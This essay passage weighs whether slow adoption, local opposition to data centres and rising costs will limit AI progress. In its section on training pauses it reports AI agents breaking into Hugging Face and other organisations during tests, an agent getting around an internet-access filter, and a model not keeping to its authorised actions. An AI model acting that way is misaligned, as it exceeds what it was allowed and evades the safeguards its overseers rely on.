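Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a passage about a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool appeared accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in such fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

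They are two of the best-known defenders of the view that society absorbs technology slowly, but unlike Keller, they don't conclude from this that AI itself will slow down. In their companion essay, they deny that their forecast depends on capabilities stalling, and argue that effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They also complain about readers who warmed to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5.

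Their critics mostly dispute the assumption that today's obstacles will persist. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present estimates of what it can't do become irrelevant. This argument has some merit, because an employer has to reorganise a great deal to use a tool that handles a third of a job, but perhaps very little to use a system that does the whole job as a competent new colleague would.

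Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them. This argument is convincing for air traffic control, but less so for an office where the main obstacle is the software's mistakes. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

*Lab vs. Life* identifies a narrower disagreement. In *AI 2027*, developers build superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress comes from moving back and forth between research and real-world use. If developers can learn what they need without customers, slow adoption won't hold them up. This probably varies by field, since developers can test a programming tool on their own staff but have to use a sepsis predictor on a ward to learn how it performs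 there.

In another reply, the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that change is gradual but argues that this does not show AI is normal, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The blogger thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

### How far AI has spread

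By OpenAI's own counts, ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Those figures are awkward for one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They dismissed ChatGPT's famous first two months, in which it reached 100 million users, as the work of curious early adopters, and pointed out that it took another year to reach 200 million. They described the curve as having bent sharply. It then doubled twice in 14 months. (The latest increase is smaller, but one interval is too little to establish another bend.)

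Their distinction between having a technology and using it is better supported. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Sam Altman's figures from August 2025 are less extreme, at below 1% of free users but 7% of paying Plus subscribers. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan put the use of generative AI at between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That estimate dates from 2024, before most of the growth in ChatGPT.

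In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year (combining figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026, and Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In the Bass model with average parameters, a product that every firm will eventually use gains about 8.5 points a year when 20% of firms use it. By that standard, AI is spreading among firms more slowly than the average consumer product did. But if only half of firms will ever use AI, the same parameters give about 5.5 points a year, and AI's pace is ordinary. We can't tell from the survey which comparison is right, because nobody knows what share of firms will eventually use AI.

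*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is what one would expect if companies had adopted AI without reorganising their work around it. Another possible explanation is that competition passes the savings on to customers before they appear as profit.

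Programmers have taken up AI more eagerly than any other trade, but the gain in output has been small. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%.

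### Review and release in software companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the main code.

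The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with that of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

The company met the target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then reached about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and 2 times after nine. With stricter statistical controls for company-wide changes, the gain by April 2026 was 1.46-fold. The pull requests also became larger, so developers hadn't simply split up their work to hit the target.

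The researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better software, because Anthropic released three improved models during the same period. The apparent learning period of most of a year, even for willing users with unlimited budgets, may therefore not be a direct measurement of absorption. When the researchers added an imaginary model release as a check, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Two estimators that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level.

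Writing code was no longer the slow step. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded largely by handing the checking to machines:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
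| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Human attention was scarce, but it limited output less once the company let AI tools do part of the checking. At least one firm has dropped human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. It is unclear whether this is wise. He et al. found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but their data would not show a fault that surfaces after two years.

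The gain also depended on the age of the code. Using AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. As with the factories, newer repositories benefited more easily from the new technology, although they also used more modern programming tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were using AI privately. They then followed the effect from the writing of code to the release of finished software. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous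 agents produced this much more than they otherwise would have:

| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people to check and assemble it. If we give the inputs equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of one stage is

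$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the material from the previous stage and *H* is human effort. Start with both at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.24. If *X* becomes infinite, *Y* reaches only 1.26. Almost all of the possible benefit has arrived by the time AI has tripled the earlier stage, and after that only more human effort, or AI that replaces it, makes a difference.

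Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their example, making writers a hundred times faster might only double the output of an economy that also needs buildings. Such ceilings on output can exist even if AI capability has no ceiling, but they last only while some necessary stage depends on people. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI tools took over part of one such stage, code review, in under a year, although people still reviewed about two thirds of the pull requests.

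The figure for releases probably understates the gain somewhat, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put three times as much into each one without publishing more often. To get closer to what customers receive, Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. People also have only so many hours a day for apps. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where a programmer's extra output may be more likely to get used.

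### From slow uptake to slow technology

Suppose that all of this is typical, and that people will always use AI some years behind what it can do. Write *C(t)* for the capability of the best system, growing exponentially at rate *g*, and *L* for the lag. The capability in ordinary use is then

$$U(t) = C(t - L) = e^{-gL}\,C(t)$$

If capability doubles every year and people adopt it three years late, they use an eighth of what is available, but what they use still doubles every year. A constant lag therefore delays growth without slowing it. Keller's argument works only if the lag keeps getting longer, or if people can absorb no more than a fixed amount of new capability each year.

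The lags before new technologies arrive have shortened, so the historical record offers little support for a fixed limit on how fast people adopt them. A fixed limit is more plausible for organisations that have to rewrite their procedures with each new generation of tools. But late adopters can skip generations. A firm that starts in 2028 will start with that year's models and need not master those of 2025 first.

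Even if the lag in adoption grew longer, it would affect capability only indirectly, by reducing developers' sales and what they learn from customers. AI developers are the first users of their own models, and can apply a new one to their own code, including the code for AI research, before anyone outside has seen it. Their staff still have to learn new tools and check the results, but if the company that He and colleagues studied is any guide, this takes months rather than the decades that David's factory owners needed.

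New software features can also reach existing users without any decision on their part. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use step-by-step reasoning. According to Altman, the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day soon rose from under 1% to 7%. Those users didn't have to learn anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly, but they count deployment as only one step in diffusion. An update can immediately improve the answers that hospital staff receive, but the hospital may still need years to change who is allowed to act on them.

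Hardware at the user's end has no such shortcut, because someone has to buy, install and maintain every robot, laboratory instrument and medical scanner, and owners keep the old ones until replacement pays. The spread of the electric motor is a reasonable guide to how fast people will adopt AI that works through such machines. The chips that train and run AI models are different, because a few cloud companies and AI developers buy most of them and already know how to use them. How fast the public learns to use AI affects those purchases only through the sales that the buyers expect.

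## Public opposition and political permission

Companies that buy AI chips also need places to install them, and a town can refuse permission. Such refusals are a matter of public consent, which Keller doesn't treat separately from absorption.

Slow learning limits only how fast a technology spreads. Public opposition can also slow it by delaying permits, or set a ceiling if it leads a country to ban the technology outright. Unlike a physical ceiling, a ban lasts only until voters or officials change their minds.

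### How a refusal takes effect

Local governments usually refuse data centres through their control of land use. A developer often needs the council to rezone a site, and the council can decline or remove data centres from the list of permitted uses. New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed them from its list in February 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously against a small data centre less than two weeks after the proposal became public, and restored the original plan for a park on the site. Councillors who approve data centres risk losing their seats. Voters in one small Missouri town voted out half their council over a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

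States and national governments control other permits, such as those for wetlands, water and air pollution. They can also declare a moratorium, a temporary ban on new applications or approvals, usually while officials write rules.

If courts can make a company pay for the harm its technology causes, insurers and lenders charge the company more or refuse to do business with it. In 1957, the US Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents because companies were unwilling to build reactors while facing unlimited claims. A law that made AI developers liable for all the harm their users caused could likewise slow AI without banning any of it.

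Finally, developers can voluntarily delay a release or stop a training run. This affects capability directly, unlike a zoning decision, which affects only where the computers are located.

### Nuclear power as a test

Modis claims that society slows down technologies that grow too fast. One of his main examples is nuclear power, which passed 1% of the world's primary energy in the mid-1970s and then, for about a decade, gained share much faster than coal, oil or natural gas had done. He suggests that this rapid growth may have caused some of the major accidents, and that it provoked environmentalists, whose criticism brought growth back towards a normal pace. He thinks the environmentalists behave "more like puppets" of deeper forces, and that governments mostly follow the public outcry.

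Opposition stopped some reactors. Austria finished one at Zwentendorf but never ran it, because voters narrowly decided in 1978 not to switch it on. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, because the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023.

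The wider slump in the United States is harder to blame on protesters. Orders for reactors collapsed well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned many people against nuclear power, and utilities cancelled almost every reactor they ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants.

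Construction costs were rising too. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attributed more than half of the US increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that increase.

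Opposition, regulation and cost are difficult to separate because each affects the others. Protests lead to hearings and new rules, new rules force engineers to redesign a half-built plant, and the utility pays interest while it waits. A utility that borrows $2 billion at 12% and waits four years for a licence before starting construction owes about $1.1 billion in interest by the time it can build.

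France built 58 reactors over about 25 years despite large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. It had a single state-owned utility and a few standard designs, and gave local opponents few ways to intervene. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in several other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea (though other researchers questioned the data). These comparisons suggest that neither protest nor the technology made a slump inevitable. It probably mattered more whether opponents could use the law to stop a plant, and whether the utility needed the plant enough to fight for it.

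None of this refutes Modis, which is a problem with his claim. If protesters stop a technology, he can say that society regulated itself through them, and if they fail, he can say that the technology wasn't growing too fast. He treats car safety the same way. American road deaths had stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for four decades before Ralph Nader campaigned for safer cars, and Modis says that if Nader hadn't done it, someone else would have. When the death rate fell after 1980, he attributed the drop to people flying instead of driving, although Americans drove considerably more miles per person in 2000 than in 1980.

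He also has no independent measure of what counts as too fast. He drew the line for nuclear power's natural growth by analogy with older fuels rather than fitting it to nuclear data.

That line allows a rough test. If opposition only corrected an excess, nuclear power should have settled onto the line and kept gaining share. But its share of the world's primary energy fell from about 6% around 2000 to about 4% in the early 2020s. Rapid growth doesn't reliably provoke opposition either. Mobile phones reached most of humanity within a few decades without meeting opposition comparable to the anti-nuclear movement.

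### Counting blocked data centres

Data centres are the part of AI most exposed to this kind of refusal, because they are large and fixed in place, and people live near them. The most widely quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition "blocked or delayed" between January and March 2026. That is roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, a company that sells intelligence about AI risks.

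The public summary doesn't separate cancelled projects from delayed ones, but many retellings describe all 75 as cancelled. Jefferson Public Radio, for example, reports that towns stopped $130 billion of construction. Fortune (2026) separately counts six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If the two counts cover similar projects, between a quarter and a third of the 75 were cancelled.

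Cancellations then increased. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, which put cancellations after local opposition at $260 billion for the first nine months of the year. About half of that, $130 billion, came in the third quarter; this is separate from Data Center Watch's figure of the same size. The climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, found fewer cancellations. It counted 16 projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the value of the halted investments at $64 billion.

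| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | not given | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The second-quarter figures, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), are lower than those for the first quarter, so opposition has not risen steadily on every measure. Heatmap Pro's and Relae's totals for the same quarter differ by a factor of two, which is unsurprising given that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

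The trackers also have to decide why a project failed. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, that its developer withdrew after months of protests and petitions. The developer blamed changes to the zoning ordinance. Both explanations could be true, since protests are one reason councils change zoning rules. Cancellation also isn't always final. According to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*, a Pennsylvania resident told reporters that developers were still pursuing a project the authorities had rejected, and had offered households $10,000 each for their support.

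### Moratoriums, ballots and polls

Jefferson Public Radio reports, without giving a source, that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums on data centres. Data Center Watch also gives a figure of "more than 300", but for bills filed in state legislatures in the first six weeks of the year.

New York went furthest among the states. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the order is narrower than the statewide moratorium newspapers described. It doesn't affect local permits, so a large project that needs no discretionary permit from the department may still go ahead. It also exempts sites used mainly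 for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. But the pause lasts until the state completes a study of data centres' environmental effects, and the order sets no deadline for that study. Legislators had passed a stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts and a one-year pause, but Hodgson Russ, another law firm, notes that Hochul issued her order instead of acting on it.

Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it (Stark, 2026, *Data Center Pushback Hit Record Levels in Early 2026, Report Says*). The White House has told federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, but the effect is limited because those agencies don't decide local zoning.

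Voters have favoured limits on data centres more consistently than governors have. In June, Monterey Park in California voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres, which stopped at least one project that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). By 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, voters around the country had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026. They chose tighter control in 46 of them, either by approving restrictions or by rejecting proposals that would have encouraged building. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) takes these figures from the election reference site Ballotpedia.

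Opponents won 46 of the 47 votes, but these votes aren't a random sample of American opinion. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project, and a town that welcomes data centres has little reason to hold a vote. The results do show that opponents usually win once the question reaches the ballot, which gives councillors elsewhere good reason to be careful.

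Some cities now restrict data centres before developers propose any. A week after the election, Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" although it had no applications for one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own moratorium until the end of June 2027. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) had already described this as a new phase in the politics of data centres. Projects that developers never propose because of such rules don't appear in counts of cancellations, so in this respect the trackers underestimate the opposition.

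National polls also show opposition to nearby data centres. In August, 75% of Americans polled by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research said they would oppose one near where they live. A year earlier, respondents had been roughly evenly split, according to Random Lengths News. Gallup found 71% opposed to one in their own neighbourhood, and opponents worried most about the use of natural resources. Both polls asked about living near a data centre, so someone who answered "oppose" could still support building it elsewhere. Nor do they measure opposition to AI, on which Jefferson Public Radio describes the country as divided.

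The journalist Matthew Yglesias has argued that data centres meet the same opposition as solar farms and apartment buildings. If he is right, the figures mainly reflect how hard it is to build anything large in the United States, though developers still build plenty of solar farms. But a general dislike of construction doesn't explain why opposition to data centres rose so much in a single year.

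### How much building opposition prevents

The 25 data centre projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares this with a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that American data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. The cancelled projects would have drawn about 4% of that amount.

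The 2026 cancellations are much larger. Heatmap Pro's total of $260 billion for nine months equals about a third of the more than $800 billion it expects the largest technology companies to invest in data centres and AI this year. This comparison overstates the effect because a project's announced value covers several years of spending, a company that loses one site can spend the money at another, and developers tend to pursue more sites than they need.

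Suppose nevertheless that opposition permanently prevents a fixed share *f* of all new capacity. If total capacity *C* would otherwise grow exponentially at rate *g*, it now grows according to

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = (1-f)\,gC$$

If opponents block a constant share of new projects, capacity still grows exponentially, but with a longer doubling time. If capacity would have doubled every year, blocking a quarter of new projects stretches the doubling time to 16 months, and blocking half stretches it to two years. To make growth linear, opponents would have to block an ever larger share. They may be doing so now, but a few quarters of inconsistent counts aren't enough to establish it.

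The data firm Sightline Climate estimates that as many as half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Local opposition is one reason, along with shortages of power and grid equipment, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of opposition alone.

Some communities have failed to stop projects they opposed. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune reports that construction began a few weeks later.

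When a town does block a data centre, the developer can look elsewhere. A reactor has to be connected to its customers by power lines, but a company can train a model almost anywhere with electricity and a good network connection. Once the model is in use, running it in another state delays answers by only a fraction of a second. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed only in 2022. Many developers went to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which had very few data centres in 2021 and hundreds of megawatts of capacity in operation a few years later.

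Developers find it harder to move data center projects elsewhere as opposition spreads. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch lists opposition groups in every American state except Hawaii and has begun to cover campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Even Texas, usually an easy place to build, had a state-level moratorium by October, according to Random Lengths News. Still, a developer needs only enough willing places. American restrictions on exporting advanced chips rule out some countries, but far from all.

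Developers can also supply their own power. S&P Global reports that about 55 gigawatts of new capacity alongside data centres in North America is in the early stages of construction, nearly twelve times the capacity cancelled in 2025. On-site power avoids years of waiting for a grid connection, and it may reassure residents who fear higher electricity bills. It does not reduce noise or the loss of farmland, and gas turbines give residents another reason to object.

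### Pauses in AI training

Zoning boards have little influence over AI models that are already trained. In 2026, the clearest limits on AI software came from its developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it later paused some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

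A broader pause followed in September. An agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

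These were mainly safety decisions, not social limits in Keller's sense. OpenAI stopped because its software had done things it wasn't supposed to do, not because its customers felt overwhelmed. It said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which depends on engineering rather than on how quickly the public learns. Politics may have contributed, since a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but that would be a matter of public consent rather than absorption.

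The shorter pauses also cause little delay. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week standstill leaves it about 8% below where it would have been. A year-long pause would leave it at an eighth of where it would have been. But a pause can slow AI as a whole only if other companies stop too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

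People who call for a slowdown, as Amodei does, share Keller's worry that change is outpacing people, but their calls count against his prediction. If society slowed AI automatically, nobody would need to organise a slowdown. Competition also makes it hard for companies to keep promises to slow down. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

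The US government has shown little interest in forcing a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. So far, legally binding resistance in the US has come mostly from towns and states, which have directed it at buildings.

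Openly released models are harder to restrain. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it, and neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. In late September, Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at 58. A pause at the leading American companies would therefore leave the world with quite capable models, and developers elsewhere could keep improving theirs. Publication keeps existing capabilities available, but training a much better model still requires a large amount of compute and a place that will accept the data centre.

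## The rising cost of each further step

A company still has to pay for its data centre after finding a town willing to take it. Keller's second limit is that new technologies "tend to cost more". Whether he is right depends on which cost he means.

He could mean the price of a fixed capability, which is the cost of getting the same result as before, such as the same test score. He could also mean the cost of the next advance, which is what a developer pays to get a better result than anyone has so far. Or he could mean total spending by everyone who develops or uses the technology. The price of a fixed capability can fall while the other two rise.

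Total spending is the least useful measure for judging Keller's argument. It equals price times quantity, so if the price of a calculation halves and customers run six times as many, they spend three times as much. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), better chips and software are making compute much cheaper, but usage is growing even faster, so total spending is rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Rising total spending therefore doesn't show that AI has become harder to improve, which would require evidence that the next advance costs more than the last.

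### Chip factories and the price of a transistor

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years. Costs since 2015 seem to have risen more slowly, doubling in about eight years. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015. The consultancy International Business Strategies put the cost in 2023 at about $28 billion, half of what Rock's law would imply ($56 billion), for a plant able to process 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month with 2-nanometre technology, the newest generation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced in 2025 that it would spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, which is also less than $28 billion per factory. These comparisons are rough because factories differ in size and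 in what they make.

Transistors got cheaper for decades despite rising factory costs because each factory made many more of them. Suppose that factory costs double every four years and transistor density doubles every two. After four years, a new factory costs twice as much, but each wafer holds four times as many transistors, so the factory's cost per transistor has halved. After forty years, it has fallen about a thousandfold. Manufacturers also moved to larger wafers and learned to get more working chips from each one.

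Even a modern factory adds very little to the price of each transistor. A $28 billion plant that runs at full capacity for five years processes three million wafers, so the plant costs about $9,300 per wafer. At the density of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a wafer holds roughly nine trillion transistors, which brings the plant's cost to about a tenth of a cent per million transistors.

Experience may have lowered costs too. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, related the price of computers, *p*, to the quantity that the industry had ever produced, *K*:

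$$p = \left(\frac{K}{B}\right)^{-\beta}$$

*B* is a constant and *β* measures how much producers learn. For computers, *β* was 0.62, so each doubling of cumulative output came with a 35% fall in price. The corresponding falls were 21% for electricity and 13% for motor vehicles. Adjusted for quality and inflation, computer prices fell by about 24% a year between 1960 and 1999.

It is harder to show that experience caused the fall in computer prices. When Jovanovic and Rousseau allowed for a steady trend over time, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant, and price cuts tended to come before growth in output. Their best-fitting model also implied that cheap computing would eventually raise productivity by 7.6% a year. US labour productivity has grown by around 2% a year since they wrote, so a falling price for one input doesn't guarantee fast productivity growth.

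The price of a transistor in the most advanced chips has now more or less stopped falling. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost of 100 million logic gates (groups of transistors that perform one logical operation) had hardly changed since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2011. TSMC advertises about 15% more transistors in the same area for its newest process, the 2-nanometre, than for the previous one. Press estimates of the extra cost per wafer range from about 10% to 50%, so the change in price per transistor is somewhere between a 4% fall and a 30% rise. Some of any increase is profit, since TSMC's gross margin is around 60%.

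The performance per dollar of AI chips has still kept improving, by about 30% a year according to a 2024 estimate by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI. Part of this improvement comes from designing chips specifically for AI, for example to calculate using numbers with fewer bits. Transistors on the main processor also make up a shrinking share of the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the cost of AI chip components in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

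### How much research Moore's law took

Factories are only part of the cost of an advance, because someone also has to work out how to make the smaller transistors. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) estimated how much research this took in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from an identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}$$

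Research productivity is the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces. Under Moore's law, growth was roughly constant, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth hadn't sped up, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by about 7% a year.

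Kurzweil's model does not allow for such a decline, but the decline was slow compared with the progress. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so keeping up the pace took only about 14% more research with each doubling.

We can also estimate what would have happened if research budgets had stayed the same. Suppose that research gets harder only as transistor counts rise. Write *A* for the number of transistors on a chip, *S* for research effort and *k* for a constant:

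$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,S\,A^{-\beta}$$

Here *β* measures how quickly research gets harder, and the figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply a value of about 0.19. With *S* fixed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold, and the doubling time would have stretched from two years to almost eight. Growth would have stopped being exponential almost at once, though it would never have hit a ceiling. This is probably the best case for Keller's second limit, but it depends entirely on the assumption that budgets don't grow.

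Critics of this measure argue that researchers became vastly more productive if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling the count on Intel's first processor in 1971 meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling it on a large chip in 2014 meant adding billions. Bloom and his co-authors use percentages because the growth theories they are testing predict that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth. That is a good reason for economists, but it doesn't show which unit matters to the people who use the chips.

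Research budgets also paid for other things, such as lower power consumption and new kinds of chip. If all of the 1971 budget went towards density but only half of the 2014 budget did, productivity fell ninefold. Competing firms may also have solved the same problems separately, which would lower output per researcher even if ideas were no harder to find.

A more basic objection is that one line of research may be exhausted while others open up. To check this, the four economists looked at crop yields, medicine and the whole US economy, and found that research productivity was falling in these areas too. Across the economy, it halved about every 13 years.

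AI research shows a similar gap between what goes in and what comes out. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents doubled every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They explain the gap with a standard economic formula:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}\,L^{0.8}$$

*Y* is research output, *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of researchers, and *A* (now a measure of productivity) stays constant on average. The exponents come from the share of research companies' output that goes to staff. If computing power doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, output rises by only 15%. So returns to computing can diminish even if ideas aren't getting harder to find, because there are too few people to use the machines.

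Papers and patents are poor measures of progress, though. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of benchmark results instead, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. They suspect that AI has been taking a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. That source of growth has a limit, because AI can't use more than all of the world's computers.

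### What scaling laws imply about cost

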